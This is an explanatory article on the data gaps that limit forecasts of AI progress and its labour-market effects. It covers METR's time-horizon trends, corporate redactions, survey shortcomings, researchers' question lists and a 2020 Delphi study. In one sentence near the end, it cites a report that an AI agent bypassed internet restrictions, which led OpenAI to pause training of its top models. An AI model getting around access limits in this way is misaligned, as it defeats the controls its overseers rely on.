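# How researchers list the data missing from forecasts of AI progress and its effects

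## What a data gap is and why forecasts depend on it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do by some date and how they will affect jobs, wages and output. Governments and companies use these forecasts to plan, and researchers use them to decide which safety problems to work on first. All these forecasts rest on data, and much of it is missing. A *data gap* is a quantity that a forecast needs but that nobody has measured, or that somebody has measured but not published, or has measured too late or too coarsely for the forecaster to use. Researchers, expert panels and economists have listed such gaps, usually in the hope that a statistical office, a funder or an AI company will fill them.

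### How forecasters work and what they need

The most common statistical method is to extend a trend. The forecaster takes an *indicator* (a measured series, such as the computing power used to train AI models) and continues the line until it reaches the *forecasting target*, the event or quantity being forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives chess as the great success of this method. In their 1995 textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. They could do this because chess had one accepted rating scale and thirty years of ratings on it. Most forecasters of AI have chosen a much vaguer target, such as machines that match people at nearly everything, and Gruetzemacher and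 colleagues noted that no metric of progress existed for that target.

Other forecasters use *expert elicitation*, which means collecting experts' judgements by a set procedure, such as a survey, interview or forecasting tournament. This method also needs data. Experts base their views on whatever indicators exist, and somebody must later establish whether the predicted thing happened in order to learn which experts to trust. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that most earlier attempts to forecast AI did badly partly because their targets were vague.

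Economists more often build a model, a set of equations that estimates employment or output from what AI can do. Work on jobs tends to start from an *exposure measure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. To estimate job losses from exposure, the economist also needs to know how many firms adopt the technology, how much time it saves them and what they do with that time. In *The Empirical Economics of AI*, a catalogue of data sources from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, Aguirre writes that hardly anyone has compared exposure predictions with what then happened in the labour market.

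Other models cover *AI R&D automation*, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some of these models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months. The credibility of that prediction depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power would slow the automated researchers, and outsiders have few figures on this.

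### What one missing number can cost

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do. Its best-known indicator is the *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. To the results it fits a curve:

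p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

This number is easy to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for a task, not the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times are those of someone new to the project, and that nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have results that a program can check.

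Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours (2,000 working hours a year, divided by twelve). In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at just under 12 hours. Going from 12 to 167 hours is an increase by a factor of about 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. The forecaster then has to multiply 3.8 by the time one doubling takes, but METR (2026), in its January release of a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, gave three different doubling times, depending on the year in which the trend line starts.

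| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Days to 167 hours, starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 60.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 340 | 440 | 130 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 500 | 650 | 190 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 750 | 980 | 290 |

Extrapolated from February 2026, the fastest trend reaches the work-month around January 2027 and the slowest in early 2028. Data showing which trend holds would therefore remove more than a year of uncertainty. Forecasters call this kind of benefit the *value of information*, meaning the expected improvement in a forecast or decision from learning an answer.

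The calculation is only an illustration, because its inputs do not quite match. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure includes this correction, but the doubling times predate it. The mismatch seems to matter little for the trend. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses a later METR results file and gives doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

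Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the forecast more than the choice of trend does. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the values from METR's data file in October 2026. The last two columns of the table start from the two ends of that interval. On the slow trend, their dates for the work-month are nearly 700 days apart. A forecaster with money for one new measurement might do better to measure where models stand now.

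There is some reason to distrust the fastest trend between 12 and 167 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes in METR's tests. Part of the rapid growth since 2024 therefore happened in this easier range, and the range from 12 to 167 hours is well beyond it. This evidence is suggestive at most, since METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),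 added far longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

### Four kinds of gap

Some quantities have never been measured. Aguirre found no panel survey (one repeated at intervals using consistent methods) that tracks AI adoption by occupation under standard job codes. Many surveys cover AI at work, but most use their own categories, and many run only once. An economist who wants to know how quickly accountants, for example, are adopting AI has no trend to extrapolate and has to guess the rate.

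Other figures exist inside companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Readers cannot check this estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and according to METR, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

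A company can close such a gap, at least in part, whenever it likes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave success rates for its agents on the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's figures to argue that AI does much worse on real work than METR's chart suggests. He says he mostly leaves out Anthropic because it has released less detail. His title overstates the case, because METR says that it measures tidy, checkable tasks, and a model can have a 12-hour horizon on those while failing at half of messier three-hour jobs. But forecasters of AI's progress on real research need success rates for the messier work, which they didn't have until 2026.

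Some measurements are too infrequent or combine too much. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it doubles four times between yearly surveys. Aguirre argues that for a technology changing this fast, a simple monthly question is more useful than a detailed yearly questionnaire. The proposal is to add a question to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of American households, asking whether people used AI tools for work in the past month. The US Census Bureau already asks some 165,000 firms about AI every two weeks, which is frequent enough, but a firm's yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of its workers use AI. Workers also report considerably more use than their employers do.

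Another kind of gap arises when people have collected the data, often well, but in separate files that cannot be joined. Surveys of firms show which ones adopted AI, and payroll and household records show who lost work, but Aguirre finds that the two are rarely linked. The missing link matters in a dispute that the catalogue describes. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found in payroll records that entry-level employment in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 13%. Another group found that exposed occupations were already doing worse before ChatGPT came out, which casts doubt on AI as the cause. Payroll records alone cannot settle the dispute because they do not show which employers had adopted AI. A study of 62 million résumés comes closer to settling it. The study found that junior employment fell by 7.7% in firms that adopted generative AI, while senior workers were unaffected.

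### When an open question becomes a data gap

An *open question* is something unknown that bears on a forecast. It becomes a *data gap* once someone says what measurement would answer it. For example, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human completion times behind METR's curve. A systematic error as large as the differences between one person and another would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short. Whether the trend is biased is an open question. It became a data gap when ErnestScribbler narrowed it to this one source of bias and asked METR, which holds the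 data needed to test for it, to share them.

Many open questions are not yet data gaps because nobody has defined what to measure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues remark that intelligence is hard to define and measure in people, and harder still in machines. No statistical office could collect a figure for how close AI is to general intelligence until somebody had proposed a scale. If a list mixes such questions with missing survey items, an official deciding what to measure next year will find fewer usable entries than its length suggests.

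### How people make the lists

The simplest list is one researcher's notes on the data they lacked in their own work. In a Delphi study, such as the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, experts answer separately, see a summary of all the answers, and then rate those answers or revise their own. In a structured interview, a researcher takes one expert through a fixed series of prompts to find the questions whose answers would most change that expert's forecast. For a panel report, a committee reviews the evidence and agrees on a text, which includes a statement of what evidence is missing.

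Researchers can also look for data gaps by starting from a model of the process. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) described how automated research could affect the pace of AI progress and people's ability to oversee it, then proposed metrics for each part of that model. Aguirre instead catalogued existing sources, from adoption surveys to patent filings, and looked for what was missing. In a ranking workshop, participants order candidate gaps by priority.

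Lists made in such different ways are hard to compare by their contents, but four questions apply to all of them.

1. Whom did the makers ask? Forecasters are likely to want whatever would sharpen a date, and labour economists are likely to want better surveys.
2. What did they count as a gap? Chan and colleagues name metrics that a company could begin to record, such as how researchers divide their time. With a broad research question it is much harder to say, years later, whether anyone has answered it.
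3. How did they rank the gaps, if they ranked them at all? Ease of collection and value of information can give opposite orders, since the cheapest number to collect may change no forecast.
4. Who acted? This is the hardest to establish. A statistical office that adds a question on AI after a list has called for one may have planned to do so anyway, and the order of events proves little unless the office names the list as a reason.

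## Lists written by forecasting researchers

In February 2015, AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how advanced AI is likely to develop, published its notes on missing data as *Possible Empirical Investigations*. The questions listed had come up in the group's work, were relevant to its forecasts and looked as if they would take relatively little work to answer.

AI Impacts listed eight kinds of missing data. One is the past and present size of the AI field, adjusted for the quality of its researchers. AI Impacts suggested studying a few random samples in depth to correct the head count. Another is how long past technology projects with clear long-term goals took to partly and fully reach them. With enough cases, a forecaster could treat human-level AI as another such project and start from the usual duration. AI Impacts also wanted the ratio of spending on hardware to spending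 on researchers. Finally, it wanted a comparison of old and new versions of chess programs and similar software, to separate the gains due to faster machines from those due to better programming.

Most of these are data gaps, because it is fairly clear what someone would have to measure. AI Impacts kept its broad open questions, such as what early advanced AI systems will be like, on a separate page. It also called the 2015 list incomplete, even as a record of the ideas it had thought promising.

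The group developed the question about hardware and software in the most detail. A forecaster can learn a lot from the trend in chips if faster chips drive most of the progress in AI, but needs other evidence if better programs do. A companion article, AI Impacts' *Research topic*, breaks the question into projects and gives each a rough estimate of the hours it would take and a value out of ten.

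| Project | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Interview AI researchers about what drove the progress they have seen | 20 | 7 |
| Look for cases where old software ran on modern hardware, or the reverse | 80 | 7 |
| Separate the two effects in existing records of performance | 100 | 8 |
| Have someone solve modern problems with 1970s or 1980s methods | 2,000 | 8 |
| Have an AI researcher solve a 1980s problem on 1980s hardware with modern methods | 2,000 | 9 |

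The work rated most valuable also takes the most time, while the interviews take the least. AI Impacts warned that the value scores only give a ranking, which is intuitive and shouldn't be taken very seriously. Dividing value by hours would therefore be meaningless. But the ranking is enough for some choices. For example, the interviews have the same value score as the search for odd pairings of software and hardware, and take a quarter of the time.

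Three years later, AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) included the hardware question again, now for a single area of AI. This time the group explained what the answer would help with for nearly every project, and marked the projects that outsiders could do. One new project was to model an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems. No such loop existed in 2018, so AI Impacts proposed measuring the closest existing equivalent of each part, such as how much research effort it takes to improve AI, and using the results to calculate how fast the whole loop would run.

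### Epoch's lists

Epoch, now Epoch AI, is a research organisation that keeps a database of notable AI models and the computing power and data that went into them. In November 2022, three of its employees, Sevilla, Ho and Heim, wrote *AI Forecasting Research Ideas* in a personal capacity, listing 19 projects for interns and students. They graded the projects by difficulty but not by importance, and described the list as the result of quick brainstorming.

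Three of the four easy projects are data sets that a patient student could compile: how long training runs last, how the speed and price of computer memory have changed, and what share of available computing power different chips supplied each year from 2010 to 2020. Epoch had calculated that a training run should not last longer than 14 or 15 months, and data on run lengths would show how close real runs came to that limit.

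AI researchers usually did not report how much computing power they had used, even in top journals, partly because they had no good tool for measuring it. One of the hard projects Sevilla and colleagues proposed was to build a tool for this into a common programming framework such as PyTorch. They hoped that reporting would then become normal, which would prevent this gap in the data.

Sevilla (2024) published *Some open questions of AI forecasting* in January 2024, a list made up mostly of open questions, with a few data gaps among them. He starred the questions that some of his colleagues found particularly interesting, including how many years open-source models lag behind the best models and how little computing power could ever suffice for a given benchmark score. He admitted that he had preferred writing the list quickly to curating it, and offered the questions to anyone willing to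 spend "a day or two" on them. That seems optimistic, since he also wrote that many of the questions, such as how to measure the quality of training data at all, need important conceptual and methodological innovations.

### The long list of 2023

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, commissioned a far bigger list. David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research wrote it, and Nuño Sempere completed it. They posted it in December 2023 as the "Long list of AI questions". *AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech, Yagudin and colleagues, 2023) gives each of several hundred questions one to three stars for importance. It sorts most of the three-star questions by what a funder could do with them, with some in more than one category.

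| Category | Suggested use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Post on a public forecasting platform | Computing power of the largest training run by a given year |
| Too hard to resolve | Pay skilled forecasters for an estimate | Time from AI automating 15% of labour to 60% |
| Data gathering | Commission a data organisation such as Epoch | Year in which 15% of new US patents are for designs generated mainly by AI |
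| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities) | Offer bounties for good estimates | Number of working GPUs in the world |
| Longer research | Give to think tanks or research fellows | Whether a better test of AI models than question-and-answer benchmarks will exist by 2029 |

*Resolving* a forecasting question means establishing what happened, so that forecasters can be scored. The authors called the boundary between tournament questions and unresolvable ones "fairly arbitrary", and two similar questions fell on opposite sides of it. They asked how many AI labs would, by January 2026, have let the Alignment Research Center's evaluation project, which later became METR, examine a model before release. They marked this as too hard to resolve, since labs might not disclose such tests. They also asked how many labs would be *publicly known* to have done so, and marked that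 as suitable for a tournament. The public count gives only a minimum, so a forecaster who wants to know how much outside testing takes place needs the answer to the unresolvable question.

For many other questions, including the computing power of the largest training run, the authors proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would settle the outcome by giving its best estimate. A question can therefore go into a tournament while the data needed to settle it are still missing, and the forecasters then have to predict the panel's estimate.

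The automation questions needed a definition as well. Mathers and colleagues took all the hours that people worked in 2023 and asked how many hours it would take in a later year to produce the same things, or close substitutes:

automated fraction = 1 − (hours needed in the later year) / (hours worked in 2023)

By the same method, they guessed that 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated, because people now write their own emails instead of dictating letters. A weakness of this method is that it counts anything that saves labour as automation, whether or not AI was responsible. A forecaster of AI's effects would have to separate AI's contribution from the rest. The researchers expected that resolving each of these questions might take a small research project.

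Only four questions in the list have the data-gathering label, and two of those concern what scientists think of molecular nanotechnology. This understates the number of data gaps. For example, somebody could count the number of working GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, but the authors filed that question under Fermi estimates. The stars are a rough guide to importance at best, since the authors gave the same question three stars, the highest rating, but commented that its relevance was "not that high".

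Forecasters have since worked on a small part of the list. Most of the 20 questions in *Future of AI* (2024), a series on the forecasting platform Metaculus, build on the list. Mathers and colleagues had recommended a rival platform, Manifold.

### What became of the entries

The 2015 question about hardware and software has a partial answer. According to Sevilla, the two contributed about equally to progress in computer vision. In language modelling, hardware contributed a factor of about 3 million (6.5 orders of magnitude) and software a factor of 100,000 (5 orders of magnitude). On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share of the combined gain is about 57%.

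Epoch's researchers based these figures on the assumption that a better algorithm is equivalent to multiplying computing power, by the same factor for small models and large ones. Sevilla pointed out that some important innovations do not fit this assumption. One is the better balance between model size and training data found with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, which gives a larger gain as models get bigger. If many innovations are like this, no single figure can describe software's share, because it depends on scale. AI Impacts had raised a similar worry in its companion article, suggesting that levels of "hardware" and "software" might not be measurable enough to explain performance.

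The size of the AI field was still an open question in January 2024. Sevilla asked how many people could work on large-scale machine learning research, and how to measure their labour while allowing for seniority and talent. AI Impacts had wanted much the same adjustment nine years earlier. Mathers and colleagues had also asked how fast the number of AI researchers would grow, which can't be resolved without the missing head count.

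Past technology projects came up again in 2023, when Mathers and colleagues asked how long it generally takes to develop a highly ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If anyone had collected cases since 2015, the results had not settled the question for the group. They gave the question one star, so perhaps few people thought it worth the effort.

More progress has been made on the question about a better test of AI models. METR introduced its time horizon in 2025, four years before the question's deadline. Mathers and colleagues had tried to define long autonomous work by the amount of text a model produces. They estimated a day's work at 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), based on 100 words a minute for eight hours, and a week's work at 420,000. But a wordy model can use 420,000 tokens on a small task. METR's unit, human working time, avoids this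 problem. Its tasks are tidy, so whether the test is "better" is still a matter of judgement, but it is hard to deny that tests beyond question-and-answer now exist.

Researchers studying the intelligence explosion have produced models sooner than measurements. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an index of its forecasting work, includes a July 2026 report on what happens after AI systems take over AI research. The report concludes that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay a technological singularity, or runaway technological progress. Such a model still needs the measurements that AI Impacts asked for in 2018, and AI companies hold many of them.

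Benchmark questions are the easiest to check. Mathers and colleagues asked when a model would reach 60, 80, 90 and 100% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge, a set of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a verified score of 97.5% in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so only the 100% threshold remains.

However, a question with a deadline may still not get a clear answer. One three-star tournament question was whether OpenAI or DeepMind would announce by the end of 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This looks like a yes, but a forecaster who had bet on no could dispute it because OpenAI chose the models by capability and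 the question specifies size.

### How the authors' models shape the lists

A list of this kind takes a few days of work, and the best entries are specific enough for a student to start on at once. But the authors see the gaps in their own models most clearly. Mathers and colleagues included 14 questions about the values to enter in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when developers could afford to train an AI model that would transform the economy. In a footnote, the author who pasted these questions in admitted to having no easy way to find out what the parameters were, and doubted that forecasters would manage it either. Sevilla, Ho and Heim also included a project on Cotra's forecast. Because the authors draw on much the same work, an entry's appearance on several of these lists is weak evidence that forecasters in general need the answer.

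The lists also reflect their intended readers. AI Impacts wanted questions that needed few resources to answer, and the Epoch researchers wrote for students, interns and people who might apply to work at Epoch. Such readers can compile a data set from published papers, but they cannot make a company disclose its computing budget or add a question to a national survey. None of the AI Impacts or Epoch lists includes the regular survey of AI adoption by occupation that Aguirre found missing.

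Researchers also don't usually record what they considered and rejected. In January 2024 Sevilla asked how much AI should be expected to raise scientific productivity, but not how much it was already speeding up researchers at AI companies. By 2026 that had become one of the most disputed numbers in the field. He may have thought the speedup was impossible to measure from outside or too small to matter yet, or he may not have thought of it.

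## The 2020 Delphi study of research questions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of experts what researchers should work on, and turned the answers into what they believed was the first research agenda for forecasting AI progress. The lists in the previous section, by contrast, came from small groups of colleagues.

The study used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed for forecasting. Experts answer separately and see only a summary of the answers, so they can learn from each other without having to defend an opinion in front of a senior colleague. To set a research agenda, the facilitator asks the panel an open question about what needs studying, then has the panel rate the suggestions. Bowel surgeons, kidney specialists, art therapists and school counsellors had all used Delphi studies this way before 2020. According to *The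 Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), the method is now central to health research, where people use it to identify research priorities and write guidelines.

### From open answers to scores

The organisers invited 32 experts, most of whom had experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part, nine of them only after a reminder. Five worked at universities, four in industry, four at nonprofits and two in government.

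In the first round, the experts answered four open questions, at any length they liked:

1. Is forecasting AI progress a well-defined research topic, or could it be one?
2. Which questions should researchers in the field prioritise?
3. Which methods should they use to answer them?
4. Which important topics are neglected?

Four facilitators merged the repeated answers, paraphrased most of the rest and grouped similar questions into clusters. This left 39 questions and 29 methods. The facilitators put the summary in a shared document, where the experts could comment anonymously. Commenting was optional, and the experts made only two minor comments.

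In the second round, 12 of the 15 experts scored the items from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for feasibility. They could skip any item, so most questions received between seven and eleven scores. The organisers accidentally left the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" off the scoring sheet, so it received no scores.

The study ended without showing the experts the average scores or letting them revise their own, although some earlier Delphi studies had experts rank research topics over two rounds. The results are therefore averages of separate opinions and do not show whether the experts would have agreed more after seeing one another's scores.

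### The scores

The panel rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question. It gave this question an average of 4.62 for importance and 3.84 for feasibility, compared with 3.83 and 3.35 across all questions. These scores come from the 2020 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The abstract of the version published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2021 still lists validation, the usefulness of forecasts for decisions, and the quality of performance metrics among the highest priorities.

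Long-term forecasts are hard to validate because a forecast for 2045 cannot be checked until 2045, and most of the older ones were too imprecise to score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore asked whether forecasters could use near-term progress to judge a long-term forecast before its date. Suppose a model predicts human-level AI in 2045 and also implies a certain benchmark score next year. The forecaster has reason to distrust the model if the actual score is very different, but learns less if the score is right, because a model that predicts human-level AI in 2070 may imply much the same score.

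The study reported importance and feasibility separately. The table combines them for nine of the 38 scored questions by multiplying the two averages, as O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did in *Expert Survey* for research on AI reliability and security.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility | Product | Rank by importance | Rank by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts | 4.62 | 3.84 | 17.7 | 1 | 1 |
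| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 15.2 | 2 | 9 |
| Which questions matter for near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 | 17.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and effective | 4.26 | 3.54 | 15.1 | 4 | 10 |
| How to identify plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 | 11.9 | 5 (tied) | 22 |
| Which indicators are most useful | 4.10 | 3.89 | 15.9 | 12 (tied) | 7 |
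| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 8.7 | 12 (tied) | 35 |
| How to aggregate and report metrics | 4.09 | 4.31 | 17.6 | 14 | 2 |
| How to collect human performance data comparable with machine performance | 3.52 | 4.15 | 14.6 | 27 | 13 |

Including feasibility in the ranking moves the aggregation of metrics from 14th place to second. Long-term forecasting, which the panel considered the least feasible topic, falls almost to the bottom. The question about human performance data, which is the closest to a data gap, rises from 27th to 13th. Validation stays first. One passage in the preprint describes it as the easiest question, but the panel rated seven others as more feasible.

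Multiplying the two scores is somewhat arbitrary, since a 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as a 2, but adding them gives the same top three. A funder might reasonably prefer to pay for important work that looks infeasible, expecting students and small groups to do the feasible work anyway.

The panel also scored methods for importance and feasibility. Hybrids of statistics and human judgement scored highest for importance, at 4.52. Trend extrapolation scored well on both, with 4.07 for importance and 4.40 for feasibility. The authors emphasized literature reviews, which scored 3.88 for importance and 4.43 for feasibility, because a newcomer to the field can do one with few resources.

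### How precise the ranking is

A difference between two averages means little if the experts disagreed a lot and there were few of them. The eight people who rated the importance of validation had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely their scores varied) of 0.74. Seven people rated the question about performance metrics, in fourth place, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The averages are 4.62 and 4.26, a gap of 0.36. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far it would typically vary from one panel to another, is:

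√(0.74² / 8 + 0.77² / 7) ≈ 0.39

The gap between validation and performance metrics is smaller than its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.2. Another panel of similar people could easily have put performance metrics ahead of validation.

The ratings were not fully independent, because with only 12 raters, at least three people must have scored both questions. Someone who gives high scores to everything raises both averages, so the difference between them is more reliable than the formula implies. But even if all seven raters of the metrics question also rated validation, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.29.

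The organisers found only 32 suitable experts to invite, so one could also treat those 32 as the whole field. Under the original assumption of independence, this lowers the standard error to 0.34, which is still about as large as the gap.

Validation scored 1.10 points higher than the question about human performance data, a gap of 2.6 standard errors. Its lead over the aggregation of metrics, in 14th place, is only 1.3 standard errors. The scores are therefore fair evidence that this panel cared more about validation than about collecting human performance data, but weak evidence for the order within the top dozen or so.

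Research on newborn health gives some idea of how many raters a stable ranking needs. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (CHNRI is the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative), Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) used an exercise in which 91 people had scored 205 research ideas. They repeatedly drew random samples of the scorers and counted how many of the overall top 20 ideas were also in each sample's top 20. Samples of 15 scorers typically matched 12 of the ideas and samples of 55 matched 15, compared with about two expected by chance. Adding scorers beyond 55 made little difference.

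Twelve raters are fewer than the smallest sample in that analysis. The comparison is loose because the health experts answered yes, no or not sure on five criteria and had far more ideas to choose from. Still, it suggests that a small panel can pick out many of the ideas a larger one would favour, but that some of its top choices would change if more people took part.

### Clusters, wording and the choice of experts

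Adding raters would not remove every problem. The facilitators reduced long answers to short questions and said that this lost nuances. They also ordered the clusters mainly by the number of related first-round answers. The experts saw this order before scoring, so they could tell roughly which topics had been popular, and this may have influenced their scores.

Part VII of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a review of the first 50 exercises of that kind, identifies compiling and combining questions as a source of bias. Two similar items in the AI study show how this can happen. The panel rated "aggregating into metrics for human comparison" as the third most important method, at 4.20. But it rated the question of how to develop a broader discipline for measuring AI, like psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities), at only 3.00, the joint lowest importance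 score of any question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the two items addressed much the same issue and that the wording may have caused the difference.

They also noticed that general questions tended to score higher than specific ones. This makes sense, since an expert who cares about any part of a broad topic can give the whole topic a high score. But broad questions are less helpful for finding data gaps, because they are harder to turn into measurements. For example, the panel gave 4.11 to the question of which AI development scenarios are most probable, but only 3.34 to how natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, affects AI's capabilities. Language models became the centre of the field within a few years. The experts may have expected this and found the question badly worded, but someone who used the scores to choose a research topic in 2020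 would have passed over natural language processing.

The choice of experts also affects the results. In the newborn health exercise, researchers and other scorers had only 10 ideas in common in their top 20s, though some of that disagreement must be due to the smaller samples. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote on LessWrong that most of the 15 participants in their study belonged to that forum's community. Five participants had published nothing on the topic, and all five were involved in developing forecasting platforms. All 17 people who did not take part had published on it.

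The study acknowledges that self-selection probably affected the results, but describes the panel as broadly representative of the people invited. The panel's bias is not straightforward, because although platform developers made up a third of the first-round panel, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments scored only 3.18 and 2.99 for importance in the second round, well below the average of 3.64 for all methods. Opinions also varied more on prediction markets than on almost any other method.

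The organisers had looked for people with experience in economics, but the panel produced only one question specifically about jobs. It asked how to forecast which human tasks can be automated, and its average importance rating was 4.12. No question asks for data on which firms use AI or what happens to their workers afterwards. The AI Impacts and Epoch lists also omit this kind of data, so the omission remained even with 15 people consulted instead of three.

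### Questions without datasets

Most of the 39 items are open questions, because the organisers had asked for questions rather than missing data. In the first round, the most common suggestions were to measure the inputs to AI research in detail and to look critically at measures of its output, both of which would require data. After the facilitators summarised the answers, the item that remained from these suggestions was "What are the most useful indicators?", with computing power, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance as examples. A statistical office could not tell from this item which of the five to measure first.

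The authors proposed most of the concrete projects themselves, after the scoring. One was a public repository of data for every proposed indicator of AI progress, including social indicators. Another was to obtain the data from an earlier study of technology forecasts, which had grouped AI with computing, and work out how accurate the AI forecasts alone had been. They also suggested comparing a Delphi study with an online forecasting platform by having doctoral students in AI forecast the same questions as Metaculus users.

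The panel gave the question of which indicators are useful an importance score of 4.10, but it did not score any of these projects, including the repository. The repository might be a poor way to answer that question. An importance score also does not estimate the value of information from answering a question.

The authors warned readers not to dismiss a question because of a low score, since at least one expert had named each question as a priority. They hoped readers would pursue any question that interested them. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it makes the list less useful to a funder who needs a reason to reject proposals.

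The study still has advantages over the earlier lists. The facilitators kept every question the experts suggested, even if they reworded it, and the authors published the number of ratings and their spread for nearly every item. Readers can therefore see which topics divided the panel and check, as above, whether a ranking is meaningful, which they cannot do with the stars and value scores on the earlier lists.

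### Later work on the panel's priorities

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the field still lacked independent validation of influential models and resolved forecasts with which to check forecasters' calibration (whether events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time). Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text, so it is better read as a summary of the field than as new evidence.

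Part of the validation work has nevertheless been done. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on resolved questions, though they caution that a good record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. The record on long-term forecasts is still limited because Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined long-term as more than five years, and few such forecasts made after their study have come due.

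The panel's second choice, using forecasts to inform decisions, has also remained difficult. Sarma and colleagues write that decision makers have underused forecasts, partly because they can't learn from a bare probability whether anything they do would change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how a projected date for human-level AI would change under different levels of investment. This recommendation is more specific than the 2020 question, and a forecasting platform could follow it.

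Concerns about the quality of metrics have become more urgent. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. Test questions also leak into training data. A forecaster who chose a good benchmark in 2020 would probably have had to replace it at least once.

There has been more progress on collecting data. Epoch's database covers several of the indicators that the panel mentioned, and METR now collects human completion times. The panel probably deserves little credit for either, since both organisations needed the data for their own forecasts and tests. The clearest sign of direct follow-up is a LessWrong reply in which Gruetzemacher and colleagues said they were working on a few parts of the agenda within another project.

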